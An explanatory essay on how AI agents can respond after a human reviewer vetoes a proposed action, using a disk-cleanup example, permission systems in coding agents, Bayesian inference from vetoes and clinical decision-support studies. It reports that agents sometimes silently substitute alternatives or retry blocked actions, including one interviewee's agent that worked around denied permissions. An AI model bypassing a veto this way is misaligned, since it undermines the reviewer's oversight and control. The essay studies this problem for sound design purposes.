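# Proposing alternative actions after a human vetoes an AI system's first choice

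## Vetoes, alternatives and the option of doing nothing

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Some of those actions can do damage, so many agents ask a person for permission before the riskier ones. If the person says no, the task is still unfinished, and the agent can stop, ask what was wrong or propose a different action. Very little research directly addresses this choice, though designers of agents make it every time they write the code behind a "deny" button.

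Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a nearly full server that several teams share. It proposes deleting a large folder of old backups that nobody has opened for a year, and the person in charge of the server says no without explaining. The folder may hold the only copy of something, it may belong to another team, or a contract may oblige the company to keep it. The person may also dislike any deletion that nobody can undo. The agent could still try compressing the folder, moving it to cheaper storage, clearing out temporary files, deleting a different folder of backups, or asking for a bigger disk.

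A user might realistically veto a deletion. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% said they were less likely to allow file deletion than other kinds of request, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. The sample came from professional contacts and online forums, so these figures can't be generalized to all programmers. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the whole C drive, asks why when an agent requests a deletion, and prefers to do it by hand if it is justified. The same person relies on backups to recover from an agent's mistakes, and backups are what the server agent proposes to delete.

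A *veto* is a decision by someone with authority over the system to forbid an action it has proposed. The *reviewer* is the human who approves or vetoes proposals. An *automated check* is a program or second model that blocks actions in the reviewer's place. The system's *first choice* is the vetoed action, here deleting the backup folder. An *alternative* is an action proposed in its place. The *no-action option* is leaving things as they are, which is also what happens if the reviewer vetoes every proposal.

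The option of doing nothing is easy to forget because nobody has to propose it. Its consequences vary by task. On the server, the disk will keep filling until programs can no longer write to it and the teams' work starts to fail, which could happen tonight or next week. In other tasks, nothing bad happens. In either case, an alternative has to be better than doing nothing, not just better than the first choice. Moving the backups to an unreliable external drive is better than deleting them, but if the disk has a month of room left, moving them may well be worse than leaving them alone.

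By itself, a veto rules out one action. It does not reject the goal or approve whatever comes next. It is often unclear how much else the veto rules out. Salerno and colleagues give the example of a password file, where a user may mean that the agent must not read the file, or that it must not attempt anything that needs the password. They want tool makers to let users specify which they mean. Similarly, the reviewer of the server could mean "not this folder" or "leave the backups alone", but usually has only one button for both.

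### Corrections, shutdowns, refusals and silent substitutions

In a correction, the human supplies the action. For example, SemaClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lets the user approve, deny or modify a request. A user could change "delete the folder" to "delete what is more than five years old", which settles what the agent does next. If the user denies the request instead, the agent receives a denial message that it can take into account, and it chooses the next action itself.

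A shutdown ends the whole task, but software differs in where it draws the line between a veto and a shutdown. A programming library for controlling OpenAI's coding agent Codex, published as docs.rs' *codex_cli_sdk/permissions.rs*, offers two answers: "Denied", the default, after which the agent should try an alternative approach, and "Abort", which stops the session until the user's next command. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, if the reviewer selects "No" and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. In the main conversation, a "No" without a comment stops the turn. If a reviewer refused the deletion of the backups without giving a reason, Claude Code would therefore stop, while Codex under the library's default would look for an alternative. A reviewer who has not read the manual would have no particular reason to expect either result.

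In a refusal, by contrast, the system declines something the human has asked for, as when an agent will not delete another team's files although its user told it to. Writers on agents sometimes use the word differently. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools, uses *refusal text* to mean the message a model reads after a person or a rule has blocked its action. It points out that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, whereas a longer message can name who or what blocked the action, confirm that the action did not take place and, for hard rules, forbid workarounds. It leaves open whether models will still retry the blocked action in another form, which the wording can discourage but not prevent.

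Users worry about silent substitution, in which the agent replaces the vetoed action with another that the reviewer never gets to decide on. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was debugging with Codex in a mode that should have made the agent ask first, and turned down several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said. The researchers are rightly careful about this story, because an agent that continues after a veto may have found a legitimate route that needs no permission. The interviewee was bothered because they couldn't tell whether this one had. The server agent could do the same thing without breaking any rule if the reviewer had earlier given it general permission to delete files in another directory that also held backups.

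Automated checks make silent substitution more likely because no human is waiting for the next proposal. In the auto-review mode of Codex, OpenAI routes requests to leave the sandbox (a closed-off area in which the agent may act freely) to a second agent. If that agent denies the action, the main agent is instructed to find a "materially safer path" or to stop and ask the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions on OpenAI's alignment blog, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, and the check approves 713 of the other 720. After the 7 denials, the agent continues by a safer alternative four times and stops to ask three times. Because the figures are illustrative, they can't be used to estimate rates. A safer path inside the sandbox needs nobody's approval, which is fine as long as the sandbox keeps out everything the user would have objected to. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for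 agents, leaves the choice to whoever configures the agent. Its settings include one that makes the agent request the missing permission and one that makes it suggest a workaround or ask how to proceed.

### Asking permission only for critical actions

*The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, a short theoretical paper by Spielberg and Azaria (2021), explicitly raises the question of what an agent should do after a veto. Spielberg and Azaria start from the problem that a human who checks every step an agent takes can stop all the harmful ones but has no time for anything else. A household robot that asks permission every 30 seconds while making dinner, for example, saves nobody any work. They propose that the agent ask only about critical actions, meaning potentially harmful ones.

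The criticality of an action is a number between 0 and 1 that rates its potential harm. "Put the pillow on the bed!" belongs near 0 and "Smash the laptop with the hammer!" near 1. Every harmful action should get a high score, but some harmless ones may too. A simple model might rate "Add some detergent to the laundry!" as critical because detergent is a dangerous substance, but that error would lead only to one needless question. Spielberg and Azaria argue that tolerating such false alarms makes criticality much easier to compute than full agreement with human values.

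That is plausible for false alarms and less so for misses. Their example of a miss is "Put the baby on the balcony!", which contains no dangerous verb or object but may be very harmful in freezing weather. They would let the operator (their word for the reviewer) list especially valuable things, so that the agent asks about any action involving them. On the server, this would work if someone had put the backups on the list beforehand.

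The agent also needs a threshold score above which it asks for permission. Spielberg and Azaria would collect actions spread evenly over the range of criticality, have several people say whether they would want the agent to ask about each one, and label it by majority vote. *P* is the set of actions labelled "permission required", and *c(a)* is the score the model gives action *a*. At a confidence level of 95%, the threshold is the largest number *t* for which at least 95% of the actions in *P* have *c(a)* > *t*. If *P* holds 200 actions, the agent could carry out up to ten of them without asking. The rule doesn't limit the number of needless questions. If the model scores actions poorly, the threshold has to drop to include the required 95%, and the reviewer again has to approve nearly everything.

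Then comes the veto. When the operator rejects an action, Spielberg and Azaria write, "it is necessary to come up with an alternative action", and they list three ways of getting one:

1. The agent proposes an alternative and the operator approves it.
2. The operator supplies the action, which in the terms used above is a correction.
3. The agent proposes an alternative and the operator rejects that as well. The operator then either supplies an action or asks the agent for another proposal.

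They add that the agent should, if possible, learn something from the rejection, and illustrate this with an invented conversation between a household robot, Robbie, and its operator, Harriet. After Harriet marks Robbie's proposal to put detergent into the salad as harmful, Robbie asks what it can learn from that. Harriet replies that detergent does not go into food. Robbie acknowledges the lesson and asks whether she would like it to suggest an alternative. She says yes, so it suggests olive oil, and when she approves, it carries on making dinner.

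Robbie asks Harriet which feature of its first choice she objected to before it offers anything else, and it does not assume that she wants another offer. An agent that does not ask has to infer the reason for the veto. Harriet's answer is also broader than her veto, since she vetoed detergent in a salad but her rule covers soup as well. A server agent that asked the same question might be told "never delete the only copy of anything", which would settle many later proposals.

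The conversation is easy because everyone knows what is wrong with detergent in a salad, and olive oil is an obvious replacement. Spielberg and Azaria do not say how an agent should generate alternatives when none is obvious, or how it should choose among several. They report no experiment and leave building a criticality model to a later paper. They also set no limit on the third way, so the agent could keep proposing alternatives for as long as the operator keeps asking.

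Applying the three ways to the server instead of the salad reveals two further gaps. First, all three end in an action or another search for one, so they leave out the option of doing nothing. Leaving the dressing off a salad is a perfectly good outcome, and leaving a disk alone for a week can be too. Second, the three ways don't specify whether the ordinary threshold for asking applies to alternatives. Harriet approves the olive oil, although it would presumably score close to 0 and the agent would normally not ask about it. If the ordinary threshold applied, Robbie could substitute the oil without telling Harriet. The three ways seem to require fresh approval for every alternative the agent proposes, whatever its score, but Spielberg and Azaria never state this as a rule.

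### Where the veto sits on the scale of automation

Engineers were working out who proposes and who decides long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human. The table lists the levels in between that matter for vetoes, in the condensed form that later authors use, with the server agent added.

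| Level | What the computer does | The server agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every way it has found to free space |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows three of them |
| 4 | Suggests one | Suggests deleting the old backups |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Deletes the backups after a yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Announces the deletion for six o'clock and goes ahead unless someone objects |
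| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Deletes the backups and reports it |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the reviewer is at lunch, the backups are still there at level 5 and gone at level 6. Taking no action is the default at level 5, but at level 6 the reviewer has to notice the announcement and veto the action in time. The time allowed therefore matters a great deal. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that in the original three-page table of 1978, the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the condensed version mentions only a restricted time. They also found it odd that the original table divides each level into functions such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it, but lists no function for stopping it, even though the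 description of level 6 includes the veto.

The original title of the table limits the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers stretched it to cover whole activities. This matters for vetoes because the scale describes one decision and doesn't cover what happens after a veto. An alternative opens a new step, and the agent need not take it at the same level. After a veto at level 5, it might make another single proposal, or drop to level 3 and show a few options. It might also jump to level 7 and substitute another action without asking, telling the human only afterwards.

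*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy is inadequate because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. It proposes treating human control and computer automation as separate dimensions and aiming for high values on both. An agent that searches the whole disk, works out five ways to free space with the risks of each, and leaves the decision to the reviewer would score high on both.

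Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when the machine filters the options and the human has no other way of learning what they are, even though offering options looks like a modest role for a machine. A reviewer who vetoes deleting one backup folder and then gets a list of three others to delete formally has more say than at level 5. But if the agent leaves out the option of extending the disk for a few dollars a month, the reviewer may never find out about it.

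## What a system can learn from a veto

If a reviewer presses "No" without comment, the agent can conclude that the reviewer would rather leave things as they are than let the proposed action go ahead, but not why. The reviewer of the server seems to prefer a filling disk to a missing backup folder, but that doesn't settle whether compressing the folder or deleting a different one would be any better. To work that out, the agent has to infer the reason for the veto or ask for it.

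### A choice between the proposal and nothing

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out a general method for inferring what people want from what they do. They treat many kinds of behaviour towards a robot, from demonstrating a movement to switching the robot off, as choices from a set of options. The person tends to pick the option they value most, but the robot doesn't know what they value. The options are often unstated, so the robot's designer has to work out what they were. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that they preferred it standing still to whatever it was about to do. Similarly, a system can infer from a veto that the person preferred the no-action option to the vetoed action.

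People sometimes choose badly, so the model works with probabilities. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times its value. With only two options, this gives a logistic curve:

P(veto) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*N* − *A*)))

Here *N* is the value of the no-action option to the reviewer, *A* is the value of the proposed action, and β measures how reliably the reviewer's choices follow those values. If *N* and *A* are equal, the probability of a veto is 50%. It rises to 88% when β(*N* − *A*) is 2, and to 98% when it is 4. When β is 0, the reviewer chooses at random and the agent learns nothing from a veto. As β grows without limit, the reviewer stops making mistakes, and each veto becomes a hard constraint that *N* is at least as large as *A*. Because the curve flattens near the top, a reliable reviewer is almost as likely to veto a nuisance as a disaster,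 so one veto doesn't reveal which it was.

The reviewer probably doesn't have just these two options in mind. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may guess wrongly when the set of options is unstated. When they model praise and punishment, they cite evidence that people punish a robot for doing worse than expected, so they compare its behaviour with what the person expected instead of with inaction. Vetoes can work the same way. A reviewer might prefer losing the old backups to having a full disk, but still veto the deletion because the agent could obviously try compressing the folder first. If the agent has always proposed an alternative after a veto, the reviewer has good reason to expect one now. An agent that assumed the reviewer was comparing the deletion with doing nothing would wrongly conclude that the reviewer would accept a full disk.

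### Four possible reasons on the server

Suppose the server agent considers four possibilities before it proposes the deletion. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the reviewer having no objection, 0.2 to someone needing the backups, 0.2 to a ban on irreversible deletions, and 0.1 to a ban on any change until tonight's job ends. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any others.

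After the veto, the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each probability by the chance of a veto if that possibility is true, then divides by the sum so that the results add up to 1. If the reviewer vetoes every objectionable proposal and no others, the products are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5. If the reviewer also vetoes one in ten unobjectionable proposals by mistake, the first product becomes 0.05 and the sum becomes 0.55.

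| Possibility | Before the veto | After, if vetoes are never mistaken | After, if the reviewer vetoes one unobjectionable proposal in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Someone needs the backups | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| No irreversible deletions | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| No changes until tonight's job ends | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The veto indicates that something is probably wrong, but it leaves the agent less sure what the situation is. The agent's best guess had a probability of 0.5 before the veto and has at most 0.4 after it. The veto doesn't change the relative probabilities of the three reasons, because each of them would have led to it.

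A second veto can be much more informative. Suppose the agent next proposes moving the folder to cheaper storage, which is fine unless nothing may change tonight, and the reviewer vetoes that too. If we start from the probabilities in the last column and keep the one-in-ten rate of mistakes, the probability of a ban on changes rises from 0.18 to 0.69, while the probabilities of the other two reasons fall to 0.14 each. Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying in this way, assuming the pieces are independent once the person's wishes are fixed. That assumption fails when a reviewer is in a hurry, because someone who vetoes one harmless proposal without reading it may well do the same to the next.

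The one-in-ten rate is a reasonable guess. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond it. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused about 6% of the required ones and 60% of the excessive ones. Only the ratio of the two rates affects the update, and 6 to 60 is the same as 1 to 10, so these reviewers would produce almost exactly the last column of the table. The match is loose, though, because refusing a required action isn't always a mistake. Some people don't want an agent to spend their money. Not everyone objected to the excessive actions, either. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked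 it to do.

An agent that assumes vetoes are never mistaken gives "no objection" a probability of 0, and no later evidence can raise it, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. If the reviewer clicked the wrong button, the agent will keep looking for a reason that doesn't exist.

The system also can't infer a reason that is missing from its list. If the human vetoed the action because the folder belongs to another team, and the list doesn't include that reason, the update divides the probability among the wrong explanations. A list of possible harms is especially likely to be too short, because people reject proposals for many other reasons. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 computer scientists to accept or reject actions proposed by an agent that writes research reports, and to explain their decisions. It sorted the explanations for rejections into 15 kinds. The most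 common was that the action would narrow the report too much, followed by irrelevance to the topic. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human can end up with worse aims than a designer would have written by hand. A simple precaution is to reserve some probability for "something else" and to ask the human for the reason when that probability gets large.

### Vetoes that are not about the action

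Some vetoes have more to do with the agent's record than with its proposal. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a 2025 study of how people grant agents access to their data, found that people were significantly less willing to grant access after the agent had made a mistake. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who stopped an agent before anything had gone wrong, particularly when an error could not be undone or they had already had to repeat the task. If the server agent broke something this morning, the reviewer may veto any deletion this afternoon. The agent would then be wrong to infer that the backups are especially valuable, or to look for a less valuable folder to delete.

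In other cases an action is blocked although nobody vetoed it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a program that shuts down while a permission request is still open. The shutdown process enters "cancel" as the response, and when the software restarts, it treats this as a human refusal. The paper's remedy is to mark the request as expired and tell the model that nobody refused. Similarly, when an agent runs overnight without a reviewer, the software should immediately block any action that needs approval, but give the absence of a reviewer as the reason. The reviewer made no decision in either case, so the agent should not treat the block as evidence of the reviewer's wishes or update its beliefs about the backups.

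### How widely to apply the lesson

An agent that knows the right reason for a veto can still apply it to too few cases or too many. After Harriet vetoed detergent in the salad, her robot Robbie could have applied the veto too narrowly and put detergent in the soup, or too broadly and stopped using it for laundry. Robbie learned her rule about food, which avoids both errors, only by asking her.

Spielberg and Azaria also give an example in which Robbie learns too broad a lesson, though they don't remark on this. Harriet complains that Robbie did not ask before acting on "Put the cat into the fridge!". Robbie asks which words made the action critical, and she names "cat" and "fridge". She then adds "cat" to the list of valuable objects, which raises the action's criticality to the maximum. But the list applies to every action that mentions the cat, so Robbie would presumably also have to ask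 before feeding the cat.

On the server, the narrowest lesson is to leave this one folder alone, and the widest is never to delete anything. Either could be a mistake, and neither mistake is always safer. If the agent learns the narrow lesson, it may propose deleting the folder next to it, which could be just as bad. A reviewer who decides on every proposal would have to veto again, but if the agent has general permission to delete, the data could be lost. If the agent learns the wide lesson, it leaves gigabytes of temporary files in place while the disk fills up.

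Several recent systems learn from people's interventions, and each needs some way to determine which actions count as similar to the one a person rejected. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that stores corrections as short notes and retrieves them for related tasks. Separately, the agent uses the developer's approvals and denials to train a small statistical model that determines when to ask next time. The model uses 13 features of a proposed change, including its size and the number of earlier denials. For example, three denials on one file lead to closer scrutiny of similar changes there, while five approvals on another file lead to fewer questions. The model can learn that a developer objects without learning why, and its designers chose in advance which features can make two actions count as similar.

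The evidence that this works is limited. Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes with invented decision histories, and used a language model to judge which changes a given developer would have wanted to review. For a cautious developer, there were four such changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

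*LiveAsset* (2026) turns a user's corrections into stored lessons, each with an explicit condition for when it applies and a criterion for whether the agent's work satisfies it. In the server example, the condition might be that a file is the only copy, and the criterion that the file still exists afterwards. A reviewer could read such a lesson and object to it, which is hard to do with a statistical model's weights. However, the lessons in the experiments came from a simulated user, who may be easier to learn from than a real one.

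*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes a method that learns when an expert takes over from a simulated robot. The method predicts where the robot was heading and marks the expert's action as better than the robot's in those future situations as well as the current one. This requires an expert who supplies the right action every time, whereas a reviewer who only says no identifies the rejected action without supplying a better one.

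An agent can avoid guessing how broadly a veto applies by turning it into a standing rule that the user confirms, but people seem reluctant to commit to fixed rules. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 29 of the 35 chose it for deletion. An agent that turned one "No" into "never delete" would be imposing a rule that most participants avoided. Yan also cites Janus, an assistant that turns a single permission decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case could be wrong for a later one.

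What a system learns from a veto can also stop being true. A veto made because of tonight's job may no longer apply tomorrow morning, while a ban on irreversible deletion may last for years. Balepur and colleagues asked 18 of their participants to decide again on some of the same proposals five months later. Agreement with their own earlier choices was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Some participants had changed their goals. One had wanted a report to begin with definitions of fall detection, which suited the intended audience, but later rejected the same proposal because "they already know what a fall is". An agent can't tell when to raise a vetoed proposal again unless it also stores the circumstances of the veto.

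### Asking for the reason

Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot should seek the kind of feedback from which it expects to learn most, after allowing for the time the person needs to give it. Information theory measures the amount learned in bits. A yes-or-no question yields one bit if both answers are equally likely. In the last column of the table, the agent's uncertainty is about 1.8 bits. A complete answer to "Why not?" would remove all of it. An answer to "Does anyone still need these backups?" would remove a little under one bit on average, but the reviewer could give it with one click.

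Coding agents seldom ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on real projects. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back after half of their prompts. Some of that pushback was unavoidable. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports that people often didn't say which brand of toothpaste they wanted until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. A question before the first proposal might therefore get no useful answer, but right after a veto the reviewer has a concrete case in mind.

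If the reviewer does explain, the agent can learn from what they chose to say as well as from its literal meaning. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it perfectly, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. Similarly, "not that folder" suggests that some other deletions are acceptable. The reviewer's choice between commenting, editing the command and only pressing "No" is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a *meta-choice*. In their example, a person who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thought that stopping was more appropriate. A reviewer who vetoes a deletion they could have edited may want the agent to drop the matter. They may also have been in a hurry, so this evidence is weak unless the agent knows the reviewer's habits.

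Stated reasons are often incomplete because one objection is enough for a veto. Several reasons can be true at once, although the table treats them as mutually exclusive. Suppose the reviewer answers that someone needs the backups. This fully explains the veto, so the probability that the reviewer also forbids irreversible deletions should drop from 0.36, but only to roughly 0.2, its value before the veto, assuming the two reasons are unrelated. If the agent takes the answer as complete and offers to delete a folder that nobody needs, there is about a one-in-five chance that the reviewer will object because the deletion is irreversible.

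People's explanations may also be a poor guide to their later decisions. Balepur and colleagues had a language model predict which proposals each participant would accept, and scored it on the same scale, where guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The model scored 0.60 with rules that participants had written about their own preferences and 0.63 with rules it had inferred from their past choices, a difference that could be chance. It scored 0.68 with the past choices themselves, and adding the reasons participants had given for those choices made practically no difference.

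That is a weak argument against asking for a reason after a veto, because these predictions were about new research questions. A reason for rejecting a section on datasets last week may have no bearing on today's report. But the server agent makes its next proposal a minute later, about the same disk and to the same reviewer. A stated reason should be far more useful for that proposal, while the record of past decisions may be the better guide for next month's.

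### Telling agents what was missing

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when they are told why an action was denied. LeanGuard is an automated check that compares each proposed action with rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Five Qwen models of different sizes worked through simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. In one version, the agent learned only that its action had not taken place. In the other, it also received the rule the action had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

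After a bare denial, the agents recovered 34 of 620 denied actions, or 5.5%. When the denial included the rule and the hint, they recovered 48 of 526, or 9.1%, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in fifty. They also repeated the denied action unchanged after 22% of denials, down from 30%. The share of tasks completed rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could easily be chance. The smallest model recovered five actions in each version, so a reason may not much help an agent that can't act on it.

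An agent "recovered" if it met the missing requirement and then carried out the action it had first proposed. In the server example, this would mean waiting for tonight's job to end and then deleting the folder, not compressing it. The experiment therefore shows that a reason helps an agent make its first choice acceptable, not that it helps the agent find a good alternative.

An automated check also gives better reasons than most reviewers do. It applies written rules, so it can list every rule the action failed, and fatigue or lost trust in the agent never affects its denials. A reviewer who types "needed" leaves the agent with more to work out, so a human's reason could well help less. It could also help more, because a person can explain what they are trying to protect, which a failed rule may not reveal.

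Sankar and colleagues also sorted all 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them. In 534 cases the agent needed a different tool, in 298 an earlier step such as checking the customer's identity, and in 185 the customer's approval. Another 252 actions needed only different details. For 88 of these, a program later found a variant that it could prove the rules allowed, usually a refund to the original payment method. The remaining 344, about one in five denials, had no fix because the agent had already done what it was trying to do or the rules did not allow it at all.

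## Whether the system should offer an alternative unasked

Once the reviewer has said no, the server agent can respond in five ways:

1. It stops, leaves things as they are and waits for instructions.
2. It asks what was wrong with the proposal.
3. It asks whether the reviewer wants a suggestion.
4. It proposes an alternative, such as compressing the folder, and waits for a decision.
5. It acts on an alternative without asking, for example by compressing the folder and reporting this afterwards.

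An agent can combine these, as the robot in Spielberg and Azaria's conversation did before it suggested olive oil.

Clinicians face a similar choice when a patient resists a treatment. *Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health-care encounters*, a review of research on such conversations, found that clinicians press on with the same recommendation, modify it, or leave the decision open and come back to it. A veto rules out pressing on, but an agent can still leave the decision open by stopping and keeping a list of alternatives until the reviewer returns to it.

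Some software routinely acts without asking. In a design pattern for AI systems that are too uncertain to act, Microsoft recommends switching to another method, and notes that users may not notice if the two methods differ only slightly. If users would notice, Microsoft says designers should consider telling them or letting them make the switch themselves, especially when the stakes are high. This advice makes sense when the first method has failed on its own, but after a veto, a small difference calls for more caution, because an alternative that closely resembles the first choice may share whatever the reviewer objected to.

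Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often agents offer people a choice. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons Claude Code stopped working in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to let the user choose between proposed approaches. Clarifying a vague request accounted for 13% and getting approval for an action for 11%. These are shares of all stops, and Anthropic does not separate out those that followed a veto, so they don't show how often Claude Code offers an alternative after one. Anthropic also found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. This seems to conflict with the 3% of turns in which Baumann and colleagues saw it ask, although the two studies may have counted different things as clarification.

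### The case for proposing

The argument for proposing an alternative straight away assumes that the human still wants to achieve the goal, that the system knows of options the human doesn't, and that judging an option takes less effort than devising one.

The first premise is usually true. The server's disk is still filling after the veto, and whoever asked for more space presumably still needs it. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by users, which resemble vetoes in that a person stops the agent partway. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which people rarely do for a task they have given up. Only 5% changed the requirements. But in another 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in a further 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Those users may well have still wanted the goal, but they didn't want the agent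 to keep working on it, so the premise also has to include wanting the agent to continue.

The second premise is partly true in the server example. The agent has listed every file on the disk and can work out how much space each alternative would free, while the reviewer has probably done neither. But the reviewer may know that one team's project ends on Friday and that its files can go. Users supplied context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, which is evidence of how often they know something the agent doesn't. In the salad example the premise is false, since Harriet surely knew about olive oil.

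As for the third premise, judging "compress the folder" takes much longer than reading it. The reviewer has to know whether the disk has room for both the original and the compressed copy, and whether the program that restores backups can read compressed files. A reviewer who approves within a second hasn't judged the alternative. Anthropic points out that people can run software to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. In some fields, checking may require the same expertise as producing the work. The agent can reduce the effort by doing the checks itself and reporting the results. Without those results, an alternative saves the reviewer effort mainly when it is easy to test or undo.

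### The case for holding back

The argument against offering an alternative unasked is that the veto may mean "stop", that a proposal narrows what the human considers, and that the human may never develop their own idea.

LookOut, a calendar assistant that Eric Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treated every refusal as a request to stop. It read the user's email and offered to set up appointments. If the user said "no", "not now", "nah" or "go away", an animated character nodded and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when somebody is too busy to answer. Disappearing was polite because nobody had asked LookOut for help with that email. It is less helpful in the middle of an assigned task, such as the server agent's task of freeing up space. Even so, a reviewer who wants another suggestion can ask for one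 in a few words, and offering it unasked makes a reviewer who wants to be left alone refuse again.

Proposals plausibly narrow people's thinking, but this is hard to demonstrate, and the best evidence available here is indirect. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 American doctors two invented cases, one about referring a patient for hip surgery and one about prescribing an opioid for back pain. The doctors could keep to the existing plan or choose an alternative involving an anti-inflammatory drug. The researchers designed the cases so that either decision was reasonable, and deliberately left out other good treatments such as exercise. Doctors who saw one alternative chose it in 44% of decisions. Those who saw two or more chose one of them in 62%, although the extra drugs were no better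 than the first.

Some of that increase could come from doctors picking at random, since two alternatives out of three options attract more random picks than one out of two. But the researchers excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks. In the opioid case, the share choosing an alternative was also 55% with two drugs on offer, 59% with three and 55% with four, whereas random picking would have produced a steady rise. In an older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, on which Altinger and colleagues based the hip case, adding a second drug instead cut the share choosing an alternative from 47% to 28%, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. In both experiments, though, changing the list of options changed how many doctors kept the original plan, even though the plan itself stayed the same. Neither experiment shows whether a list stops people from thinking of something else,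 because the doctors could only choose from what was on it.

The third premise concerns timing. Suppose the reviewer is about to remember that a disk image from a retired test machine takes up a third of the disk, but half a second after the veto, the agent proposes compressing the backups. The reviewer approves this because it is good enough, and never thinks of the disk image. Nobody notices the loss, and the agent records a success. The loss is small if the agent's alternative is nearly as good as the human's would have been, and large if the human knows something important that the agent doesn't.

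A short pause before the system offers an alternative would help. Horvitz measured how long LookOut's users spent on an email before they wanted to schedule anything. He found that this time increased with the length of the message, up to a limit, and he built the delay into the system. LookOut also waited longer for an answer if it heard the user say "hmmm". An agent could similarly wait a few seconds after a veto, or show an empty text box, before it suggests its own alternative.

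### Redirecting doctors instead of stopping them

For decades, hospitals have used software that objects to doctors' orders, usually with a warning that the doctor can override. The roles are the reverse of those on the server, since here the human proposes the action. In 2003, Bates and colleagues drew on their experience to write ten "commandments" for such software. The list, which Cardiovascular Business' *Clinical Decision Support* reprints, warns that doctors will strongly resist stopping and includes the rule "Changing direction is easier than stopping". In a talk that HealthExec's *HCLF* reports, Bates added that giving doctors another option has a better chance of success.

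In an earlier trial that Bates co-authored, clinicians accepted a suggested alternative far more often than advice to cancel. *Automated evidence-based critiquing of orders for abdominal radiographs* (Harpole, Khorasani and colleagues, 1997) tested software that commented on orders for abdominal X-rays. When it warned that an X-ray was unlikely to show anything useful, clinicians cancelled 3% of the orders in the first phase and 4% in the second. When it recommended a different view, they switched in 38% of cases in the first phase and 55% in the second, when some of them saw stronger messages. Clinicians rarely cancelled even though the warnings were usually right. In the second phase, only 5% of the X-rays the software had called unpromising showed a problem, compared with 20% of the rest.

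The warnings with and without an alternative can't be compared fairly because they covered different clinical situations. A doctor who switches views still gets a picture, unlike one who cancels. That does support the first premise of the case for proposing, since an objection to the means left the doctors' goal intact. But it also suggests a danger, because doing nothing was often best for these patients and doctors would hardly ever choose it. A reviewer who still wants more disk space might likewise accept a poor alternative when leaving the disk alone for a week would be better.

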